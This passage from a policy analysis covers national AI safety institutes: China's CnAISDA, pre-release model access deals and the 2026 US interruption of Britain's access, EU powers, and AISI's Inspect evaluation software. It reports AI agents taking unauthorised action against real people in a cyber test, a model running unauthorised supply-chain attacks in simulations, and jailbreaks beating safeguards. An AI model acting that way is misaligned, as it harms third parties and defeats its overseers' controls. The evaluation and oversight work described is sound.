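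Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support. An official first confirmed this publicly in July 2025, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI. The official, Huo Fupeng, heads a centre at China's main economic planning commission and spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Singer and colleagues had named the same commission as a possible sponsor a month earlier, and Huo's position there is consistent with their suggestion but does not prove it.

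### Where the label and the structure came from

Chinese interest in a national institute emerged in June 2024, when several panellists at a BAAI conference responded warmly to remarks by the American physicist Max Tegmark. In July the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Over the following months, according to Singer and colleagues, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become the institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. With a coalition, the government did not have to choose among them.

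China's copying of the label is very well documented, because the organisers named what they were matching. It is less clear that the content came from Britain. CnAISDA's launch document lists the work of institutes abroad as evaluation, research and standard setting. Singer and colleagues think this largely parallels the British institute's three functions, and two of the three do match. But Britain's third function was exchanging information, and standards were more of an American speciality. The organisers were probably working from a general idea of what such institutes do rather than from the British mandate.

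CnAISDA's coalition structure may not be a copy. Singer and colleagues write that it follows the approach of Canada, France and India, but France and India announced their institutes in January 2025. Zeng Yi, a Chinese Academy of Sciences professor who later appeared among CnAISDA's experts, had already shown a slide at the United Nations in September 2024 about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", presented as roughly analogous to an institute. Canada's plans were older, so they could still have been a model, but rivalry between Chinese institutions explains the structure well enough without one.

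Some of the concern about safety came from within China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that CAICT published a framework for AI security in 2018. Chinese uses one word for "safety" and "security", however, and in the framework it did not necessarily mean what people at the 2023 British summit meant by "safety". In a 2021 ethics document, the science ministry called for AI to remain under human control. The British summit gave people who already held such views a kind of official body to ask for, and evidence that other governments took the idea seriously.

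### Who tests Chinese models

Some of CnAISDA's members run tests that CnAISDA itself does not. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, published a framework for managing severe risks and a technical report on 18 large models. According to Concordia AI, the report assessed whether the models had crossed warning thresholds in areas such as hacking, biological and chemical risks, strategic deception and self-replication.

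These tests closely resemble Western ones. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an update by Singer and colleagues, cites a comment by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the laboratory's work had moved closer to American and British evaluations in both the risks it tested for and the methods it used. The laboratory also used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Diplomats and professors brought the institute's title to China, while researchers at one laboratory picked up its tests. The researchers' adoption of the tests looks like DiMaggio and Powell's normative isomorphism, and it did not require membership in the Network.

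CAICT's testing is more official and harder to learn from. CAICT launched a safety benchmark in April 2024, ten months before CnAISDA. In July 2025 it published ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, including detailed tests of how safely they handle coding. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese. Most of its results are anonymous, so outsiders can learn that a Chinese model failed but not which one.

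In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to the benchmark. That brought its plan much closer to the British list of 2023. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* cautions that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the plan, and that it was unclear when CAICT would fully test for the new risks.

Whether this amounts to decoupling, in Meyer and Rowan's sense of a form without the work behind it, depends on what one expects a safety institute to do. CnAISDA has never claimed to test models. One small body can reasonably handle diplomacy while laboratories with equipment and specialists run the tests, and Britain would gain little from a Chinese institute that duplicated CAICT. The members also bring their testing work into the diplomacy. At a closed-door meeting that CnAISDA organised in Shanghai in July 2026, Yao presented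 Tsinghua's work on automated evaluation, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for rating the maturity of an organisation's safety capabilities. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that more than 70 people took part and discussed how countries might recognise each other's standards.

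But a division of labour needs someone to assign the work, and there is no sign that CnAISDA commissions its members' tests, checks them, or has any say in which models they cover. CAICT was testing before the coalition existed and would presumably continue without it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own models, so it is not a neutral tester. More than a year after the launch, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) still found that Beijing had no clearly empowered body for evaluating frontier risks.

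"Decoupling" therefore seems too harsh a word for CnAISDA, which is fairly candid about its role, but calling the coalition "China's AI safety institute" overstates what it does. A foreign official who hears that title may well assume that somebody in Beijing examines each new frontier model before release, as the British institute tries to do.

Other countries have also built institutions faster than tests. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose leaders include Zeng, used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict that pattern, but it could also arise because announcing an office takes less time than hiring evaluators. One year's assessment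 cannot separate the two explanations.

### How the ideas changed on the way

Singer and colleagues argue from the Chinese case that ideas about AI safety can spread between very different political systems without a treaty if they fit national interests, and that they take a different form in each place. On this view, helping each country take up shared technical concerns in its own way may be more productive than negotiating a formal global structure.

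Their best example is the set of promises AI developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those levels. One Chinese company, Zhipu, signed. That December, a Chinese industry alliance guided by the industry ministry issued a domestic version with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. CnAISDA's members relaunched a revised version in July 2025, which was the most concrete result of the coalition's first year.

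AI Frontiers describes the Chinese commitments as closely mirroring the Seoul ones. The commitments that Concordia AI lists cover safety teams, testing, data security, infrastructure, transparency and research, with international exchange added in 2025. They do not include a promise to hold back a dangerous model, which is the most important difference from the Seoul commitments. The 2025 revision mentioned preventing risks in "frontier fields" without specifying them, and it dropped the original's references to AI agents and robots.

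It is also unclear which companies are bound. Concordia AI counted five new companies joining the original 17, while AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. Western companies have also kept their Seoul promises unevenly, but AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise reports that Chinese developers acknowledged testing for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted it, so the "different form" is probably weaker in some respects.

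Other changes reflect what the Chinese state wants from AI. Its rules on generative AI require safety assessments that are mainly meant to keep out politically sensitive material. According to ChinAI, CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 model and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk. The American centre, CAISI, had marked DeepSeek's models down for repeating Party narratives. Testers in both countries now check the same company's models for political faults, but they define those faults in more or less opposite ways.

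But CnAISDA stayed closer to the British original on catastrophic risk than some institutes in friendlier countries did. Its launch document called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might threaten humanity. Singer and colleagues observe that when France and India announced their institutes a few weeks earlier, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

### Singapore, Canada, France and India

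Four other governments also built their institutes from existing bodies. In 2024, Singapore gave the role to a single research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, which it had set up in 2022. Canada, France and India each spread the mandate across several existing organisations. The French body, INESIA, includes Inria and LNE, the two research bodies behind France's 2024 evaluation programme.

Only Singapore's institute has published much evaluation work, mostly through the Network's joint tests, which Singapore leads. The Canadian, French and Indian institutes do not seem to have published any evaluations of frontier models on their own. Canada and France have tested models as part of the joint tests, but readers cannot easily tell what either institute would conclude by itself. India is outside the Network, so it has not been able to publish through the joint tests.

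Using existing bodies saved these governments the slow work of recruiting a new team, which must have appealed to countries without Britain's budget. Having an institute may not have been what won them a seat in international talks. Singapore, Canada and France all belong to the Network, but Australia and Kenya joined it without an institute.

Singapore probably gained the most, because it had something to contribute. It has worked on red-teaming with BAAI, a member of the Chinese coalition, and also works with Britain and the United States. France had an institute to present when it hosted the Paris summit weeks later. India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, though its institute is very unlikely to have been the reason. That summit did little for the testing of frontier models. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that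 the summit's declaration did not mention frontier AI. Participants adopted the Trusted AI Commons, a shared repository of open-source tools and benchmarks, but it had not launched publicly when DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) described it.

### What China got for it

China also wanted to join the Network. Individual Chinese experts had attended some of its first meetings in San Francisco, but China was not a member, and DigiChina thought this was at least partly because it had no institute. That is hard to believe, because Australia and Kenya joined without one, and China has had its counterpart since February 2025 but is still not a member.

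CnAISDA has instead brought China a good deal of discussion with other countries. The meeting in July 2026 drew members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. Singer and colleagues expected a larger effect at home, where Yao, Xue and others could use the prestige of a successful launch in debates about regulation. Meanwhile the government has been building a channel that does not depend on Western invitations, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which opened in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding countries. The founders that China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, are all outside the Network.

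The Chinese and American presidents agreed to hold talks on AI after meeting in Beijing in May 2026. If the two sides want to discuss test results, each needs a technical counterpart. Asia Society considers the existing bodies mismatched because CAISI is a government agency that tests models, while CnAISDA is a network that does not. By that June, American officials, including CAISI's, had not engaged seriously with China's safety researchers. Asia Society thinks the talks could push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few CnAISDA members and give them real authority. China would then have something much closer to the British institute than the network it launched in Paris.

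## Agreements for access to unreleased models

A government can freely copy another's mandate, but to test a model before release it needs the developer's permission, unless a law gives it the right. Developers usually grant that permission in an access agreement. In August 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that the British institute had pre-release access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States could match this. If he was right, institutes elsewhere had not copied arguably the most valuable part of British practice. Within two months the White House had interrupted Britain's access.

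### What an agreement can settle

Two institutes that both test models before release may do very different work, depending on what the developer allows. The length of access is the easiest term to compare. The British institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers sign voluntarily, asks for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures and argues that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. They rely on existing tools and public benchmarks instead. Short access therefore encourages institutes to use the same tests, even when they don't intend to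 copy one another.

Giving evaluators more time can delay the developer's release. The model may also change so much during testing that they end up evaluating a version the public never gets.

An agreement also determines how much access the evaluator has to the model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probability the model gave to each word, and may allow the evaluator to train the model further on new data. White-box access adds the rest, including the model's internal activations and the signals developers use to adjust it in training.

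A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of seeing that answer at least once in *n* attempts is

*1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n*

The chance of seeing the dangerous answer in 1,000 attempts is under 10%, so a black-box evaluator would probably report nothing. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, without waiting for it to turn up. This works only for answers the evaluator has thought of, but for rare ones it is much better than sampling.

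The same probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design, which is one reason developers hesitate to share them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage such risks by keeping the model on their own servers and giving evaluators access through a controlled interface. That seems right for ordinary commercial secrets, but the interface does less to limit what evaluators learn and remember, and an institute learns a lot by testing several competing companies.

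Safeguards can also hide what a model is able to do. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain detailed information about them, and a test of the finished product can't show whether it does. Developers can solve this by supplying a version that hasn't been trained to refuse, or by switching off the filters around the model. In its *Incident Report* on a cyber test in 2026, the British institute explains that it tests models with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet. The report also shows the danger of doing so, because the AI agents in that test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

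Developers can also share information that evaluators cannot get by prompting the model, such as what they removed from the training data or how their own tests went. Sometimes they share very little of it. OpenAI once assured METR, an American evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could not check this against the results, though many evaluators get even less.

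Finally, an agreement can settle who sees the results and who may publish them. An evaluator who needs the developer's approval for every sentence may learn a lot but be unable to tell the public any of it. Outsiders know least about this term because both governments have described their arrangements mainly through announcements.

### The British and American terms

Britain's institute, AISI, started first. According to its blog, it had begun testing models before deployment by February 2024. That April it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff.

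The American institute signed its own memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they provided for access to major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to give the companies feedback "in close collaboration" with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

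The Americans probably learned from British experience of testing before release. The timing fits, the two institutes were in close contact, and the Americans included the British in their plans. But, as with the mandates, both governments were dealing with the same few companies, which could also explain the similarity. The Americans need not have copied the form of the agreement, because a non-binding memorandum is an obvious choice for an agency that cannot compel anyone.

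Both governments have since widened their arrangements. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described voluntary work with both institutes on improving safeguards, and Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that the developers had provided deep access to their systems. Britain signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December. On 5 May 2026 Britain announced a partnership with Microsoft, and the American centre, CAISI, announced agreements with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. Because these announcements came on the same day, the two governments probably coordinated them, or Microsoft did, rather than one government copying the other.

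| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Testing before release by February 2024 | Memoranda of August 2024 |
| Developers named by mid-2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Safeguards | Some filters off in cyber tests | Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed |
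| Stated subjects | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards, resilience of society | National security, product improvement, international competition |

The American entries come largely from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. When it was published, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Evaluators from across the American government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST also reports that CAISI renegotiated its earlier deals to match the commerce secretary's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the renegotiated deals included the 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

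The American agreements survived a change of president, which was far from certain in early 2025, but their purpose shifted. In 2024 NIST presented them as research on AI safety, with a British partner. By 2026 it was presenting them as a way for the American government to understand national security risks and track the competition, and its announcement mentioned no role for Britain.

### The joint tests of late 2024

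Before that change, the two institutes used their access together. They published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and another of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Both evaluations covered biology, cyber-attacks, and software and AI development, and the Claude evaluation also covered safeguards.

Each institute ran its own tasks on the same model, and they compared the scores with those of models already on the market. Separate tests are a better check than having one institute repeat the other's test, because a badly written question in the London institute's test would not affect the result in Washington.

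Neither evaluation found a dramatic jump in capability. Publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's safeguards in most cases, which was the most uncomfortable result. The American institute found that o1 stood out mainly on hacking challenges that involve cryptography. In both reports, the evaluators called their findings preliminary and warned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

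Both reports also appeared after the models were released, about four weeks after for Claude and two weeks after for o1. The developers could learn of problems before release, while everyone else had to wait until the reports came out. Readers could not tell from the reports whether either company had changed its plans because of the institutes' findings.

The institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 in 2026 needed no access agreement, because the model is open-weight. By then, working together on American models had become much harder.

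### How Britain lost access in 2026 and got it back

The American government began by restricting customers. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of powerful models. It called for a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government 30 days before a broader release. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that the order included a promise not to turn this process into a licensing regime.

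Officials had already gone further before the process existed. They issued an export control order to Anthropic, which withdrew its Mythos and Fable models (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, CNN). Two weeks later they asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the American government had asked a domestic company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. It was not in a strong position to refuse, because its main rival had just withdrawn two products under an export order. By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models.

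US officials completed the voluntary framework in early August. Its pre-release tests measure whether a model can carry out cyber-attacks. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, stresses that the government was inviting developers to take part and could not compel them. *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that the review covers only closed models. Excluding open-weight models makes some sense because a government cannot control who uses them after release, but that is also a reason to test them beforehand.

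A month later, on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework. While it was unpublished, no other institute could have copied it or told a developer whether passing the American tests would satisfy the institute's own requirements.

By then the British institute had already been denied early access to one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and in the first days of September released it only to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to extend access to partners in the United States and abroad. In the same week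 the British institute tested OpenAI's new flagship model, Astra, even though OpenAI rated its cyber capability as "critical".

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official called this the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

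That aim is understandable. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, a government will want to fix its own software first. Each additional tester is also another place from which the model could leak. But Britain had tested Astra about three weeks earlier, so either the American agencies had finished with it unusually quickly or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

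The request came at an awkward time for the British testers, because Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the institute's second setback in a month.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Straits Times. Reuters saw this as part of a softer line on international safety work. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force had told developers they must report security incidents involving their models.

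Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports. It probably understates the interruption, because Britain had missed Mythos 5.1 about three weeks before the first report. Even 17 days is a long time if a developer gives an institute less than a week with a model. An institute that regains access after the launch has missed the period when its findings could most easily have affected the release.

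### Whose consent Britain needs

In 2026 developers were mostly willing to let Britain test their unreleased models, but their own government stopped them. Britain needed the consent of both, although only the companies had made it any promises. Critics of voluntary testing usually worry that a developer will refuse.

A British law requiring companies to let the institute test frontier models before selling them in Britain would have been of limited help. If an American export order forbade a company to hand over its model, the company could obey both governments only by staying out of the British market. The law might still be worth having, because a White House request is much weaker than an export order, and a company could answer such a request by citing a legal duty that a purely voluntary agreement does not create.

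British ministers had left this option open. In August, Narayan told Sandle that the government would look at regulation if the voluntary system no longer protected the public well enough, and that he did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism". *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that, after the reversal, Britain was preparing to press for tougher security measures and international regulation. International rules would at least address the right problem, because they could bind the American government as well as the companies, but it is much less likely that Washington would sign them.

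### What the other institutes receive

Most members of the Network have neither a frontier developer at home nor an agreement with one abroad, so what they learn about unreleased models depends on what Britain and the United States pass on. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that officials at the two institutes ask whether an item might contain a company's proprietary information, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If the answer to both questions is no, they would share the item with the whole Network. If either answer is yes, they would hold it back for now, or perhaps give it to a trusted ally. Unclear cases would need individual judgement.

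By this test, the institutes can freely share evaluation standards, testing software and lessons about how to run an institute. Detailed test methods are harder to classify, because a method for drawing dangerous knowledge out of a model would also be useful to a criminal. Results from pre-release tests are also harder to classify, even once the model is on the market. Thurnherr would normally give the Network no access to unreleased models or to any results from before their release.

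Thurnherr's main argument is that a company may lose trust and stop cooperating if it sees its secrets circulating among ten governments, and an institute without legal powers could then do very little. The argument is persuasive, but it means that smaller institutes can copy Britain's testing methods without ever getting to test models as early as Britain does. Their findings therefore come too late to influence a release. Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could leave all the institutes with the same methods.

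In September 2026 the White House treated Britain much as Thurnherr had advised Britain and the United States to treat other countries. She had assumed that those two countries would decide what to share.

In April 2026, after the British institute had shown that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) names France, Germany and Canada as the intended partners. The institute made an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May, and Britain issued a joint statement with Germany in June.

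The agreement with Canada came on 13 October, two days after news of the White House's reversal. Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out plans for compatible security standards, regular exchanges about what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them, and better information sharing. Sensitive reports may go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the two countries' intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This fits Thurnherr's advice to keep delicate material among trusted allies.

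The two governments promise less about testing. They will be "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and they do not mention giving Canada access to unreleased models. Britain may not be free to offer it, since the models belong to American companies. Canada benefits from British methods and some British findings, but its institute will still mostly test models that the public can already use.

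### The European Union's legal powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers over developers of general-purpose models, rather than relying on agreements with them. Acting through the AI Office, the Commission can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can require the developer to give access to the model through an interface, or even to its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

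The Act has been law since 2024, and developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025. The Commission could enforce those duties only from 2 August 2026. By early December it had held these powers for four months, too short a time to show how a developer would react to an evaluation it did not want.

They are also less of a substitute for the British arrangement than they look. The Act regulates models that developers place on the European market, so the AI Office's position is strongest after release, while the British institute tries to get access before release. The closest provision to British practice is in the code of practice, which expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues complain that the code never explains what "appropriate" means in practice, and suggest it could be read as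 black-box access with minimal information or as full white-box access. A developer could choose the first for a dangerous new model and still claim to comply.

The EU's main advantage is that it can require developers to give it access. A developer can refuse the British institute without legal consequences, but if it refuses the AI Office, it could face a large fine or lose its European customers. The Office may not have enough skilled evaluators to use this power well, since it was slow to fill its senior technical posts in 2024.

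### Does dependence make an institute cautious?

Supporters of voluntary access argue, with some reason, that it gives evaluators earlier and deeper access than a law would. Developers often give CAISI models with the safeguards removed, which a company's lawyers might resist if a regulator demanded it. NIST wrote its agreements to adapt to rapid changes in AI, while the EU needed two years to move from passing its law to enforcing it. And as Thurnherr points out, an institute may not know what specific information to request. This limits the use of legal powers, whereas a friendly engineer at the company can tell the institute what to ask for.

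Voluntary access has been patchier than this suggests. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators get inconsistent access and limited information that they often cannot verify, and even the well-connected British institute had only days with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Goodwill is clearly enough to get an institute access, but the developer still decides how long that access lasts.

More seriously, the critics of 2024 worried that institutes that depended on developers would go easy on them. The British institute's publications give some reason to doubt this. Its testers told The New York Times that they got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). On 28 September, even though access to new American models was in doubt, the institute published its finding that Astra carried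 out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Other evidence points the other way. When Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, the Cabinet Office told reporters only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with its industry partners, including Anthropic. In the United States, CAISI has done dozens of evaluations but is best known for detailed results on Chinese models, which it can download without asking. Its relative silence about American models may be meant to protect their developers, keep dangerous details secret, or satisfy its political superiors, and the silence alone doesn't show which.

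Published criticism can't settle the question, because outsiders can't see what an institute left out. It would help if, once each model they had tested was on sale, both institutes disclosed how many days they had to test it, which safeguards were off, and any changes to the report that the developer requested. None of that would reveal a trade secret or a dangerous method.

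## Shared testing software and test environments

The British institute, AISI, released its testing software, Inspect, as open-source code in May 2024, so other institutes can use it without permission. AISI runs many of its own evaluations on Inspect and develops it with Meridian Labs, whose founder, JJ Allaire, created the program. An institute still needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, but if it gets no early access, it can test the model in Inspect once the model is on sale.

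### One test, step by step

A small institute might want to test whether a model can break into a badly protected web shop. The model would have to find a code word hidden on the shop's server, then explain in a paragraph how the owner should fix the flaw. AISI's manual, *Inspect*, divides such a test into a dataset, a solver that produces the answers, and a scorer that grades them.

The dataset is a table in which each row holds a prompt and a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for grading. This one might have forty rows, one for each badly protected server. Inspect runs each row once unless the evaluator asks for more. If a model can break into the web shop's server in three runs out of ten, a single run will show a failure 70% of the time. Averaging over forty servers partly evens out this luck, but one run reveals very little about any particular server.

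For an ordinary question, the solver sends the prompt and collects the reply. A task like breaking into a server needs an agent loop, which lets the model use one tool after another until it submits an answer. AISI's *ReAct Agent* recommends Inspect's built-in loop as a baseline and notes that hand-tuning an agent to do better across varied tasks is surprisingly hard.

By default, the loop allows one submission. The manual's own hacking example allows three. If each try had an independent 30% chance of success, then

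*chance of success within three tries = 1 − (1 − 0.3)³ ≈ 0.66*

Real tries are not independent, because the model learns that its last answer was wrong. Still, changing one number could roughly double the score without changing the model. The loop also stops when the conversation fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so a slow, thorough model could run out of room before it finds the code word.

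The tools here are a command line and perhaps a text editor. Inspect returns at most 16 kilobytes from each use of a tool, so a clue in a long file may never reach the model. Another setting controls how much reasoning the model does between commands, and its default varies by developer and model. An institute that keeps the default may be comparing one company's model at high effort with another's at medium.

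The model's commands run in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the institute's own computers. If the evaluator supplies no configuration, Inspect creates a sandbox with no network access. But the web shop test needs two machines, the attacker's and the shop's, so the evaluator writes a custom configuration. AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that this replaces the automatic configuration, including its block on network access. Docker, the program that usually runs the sandbox, then allows internet connections unless the evaluator blocks them again. A model with internet access can look up hints and download better tools, which may raise its score.

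A simple scorer checks for the code word and passes any submission that contains it, even one that also contains nine wrong guesses. A judge model has to grade the written explanation, and by default Inspect uses the model under test. A model that has misunderstood the flaw may well approve its own mistaken explanation. If the institute compares five models this way, each is graded by a different judge. AISI described the same default in the manual of July 2024, so it has lasted more than two years. The default is convenient because the evaluator needs access to only one model. AISI now also offers a setting that stops the scorer from defaulting to the model under test.

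Finally, Inspect writes a log of the run. A score of zero on the web shop could mean that the model lacked the skill, that it refused to try, or that the shop's server was broken, and the log can show which. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that the institute's evaluations produce thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long. Because reading them is a lot of work, a companion program uses a language model to search them for refusals, faulty environments and signs that the tested model had detected it was in a test.

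Most of these defaults are sensible starting points, but an evaluator can change any of them, so two institutes could both truthfully report that they used Inspect and have run quite different tests.

### Who uses Inspect

Copying is easier to show for software than for mandates, because users of a program generally know, and often state, where it came from. The best record comes from Apollo Research, the private evaluator. According to AISI, Apollo tried Inspect for three months, then retired its own testing framework and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. It cited "features which would take us months to build ourselves", including secure sandboxes. That counts as learning, since Apollo checked that the tool worked before adopting it. But Apollo checked only the engineering, and a trial like this can't show whether tests written in Inspect catch dangerous models.

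METR, the American evaluator, contributes code to Inspect and has built its own cloud platform on top of it. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. Canada's Vector Institute, an AI research body, maintains one of the add-ons listed in AISI's *Inspect Extensions*.

Use by governments, which matters most here, is less well documented. AISI says that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing tools, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes use Inspect, but neither source names them. Among model developers, the Shanghai AI Laboratory is a documented user. Inspect has clearly spread beyond Britain, but it is hard to tell how many institutes depend on it and how many have only tried it.

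The main alternative is Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which institutes used in a joint test in 2025. *Best Practice*, July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, names both programs as having many public benchmarks already installed. The choice between them may not matter much for running a public question set.

Singapore's interests differ somewhat from Britain's. Its institute has written for the Network about testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), so an institute that mostly advises businesses might reasonably prefer a Singaporean tool such as Moonshot. No frontier evaluator as prominent as Apollo or METR seems to have built its work on Moonshot. It would be a pity if Moonshot disappeared,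 because running the same benchmark in both programs is an easy way to find mistakes in either.

In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which describes the equipment and working methods around a test in five layers. "Evaluate" is Inspect, and "Isolate" covers the sandboxes. "Connect" manages and records calls to the developers' models, "Run" is the platform on which researchers work, and "Scale" provides the computing power to host the largest open-weight models. AISI suggests that organisations use the layers as a plan for "building their own AISI", and it showed the Playbook to the Network's members in Seoul that July. This makes mimetic isomorphism unusually easy, because AISI has published the instructions for copying it. It is too early to identify an institute that has followed them.

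### What a small institute gains

A user can install Inspect with one command, connect it to models from more than 20 providers, and write a simple question test in about a dozen lines. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The months that Apollo expected to save could amount to most of a year's progress for an institute with a dozen staff.

Shared code should also contain fewer errors than code that each institute writes alone. A mistake in an in-house scorer can go unnoticed for a long time because wrong scores look just like right ones. More people use and inspect a shared scorer, so someone is more likely to find the mistake, but until then it affects everyone who uses the scorer. Inspect's documentation describes one such problem. If a command in the sandbox produces more than 10 megabytes of output, the built-in sandboxes keep only the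 last part and report success. A scorer that reads this output could mark a correct answer wrong without an error message.

Repeating a test also becomes easier. A second institute can take the first one's files, change the name of the model and run the test again, then compare logs if the scores differ. A true repeat also requires an identical sandbox. The default sandbox uses a software package that its publisher can update without changing the name, so a test run in March and again in September may run on slightly different machines. AISI explains how to pin an exact version.

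### How the tool could become hard to leave

Some of these gains could also lead to lock-in, where people keep using a method because changing it has become too difficult. An evaluator short of time will pick from the 200 ready-made tests, and the next evaluator will choose the same ones so that the results can be compared. After a few years, the institute has a long series of results, all from Inspect's agent loop and scorers. If it then moves to a better tool and scores jump, it can't easily tell whether the models improved or the new tool allowed more attempts.

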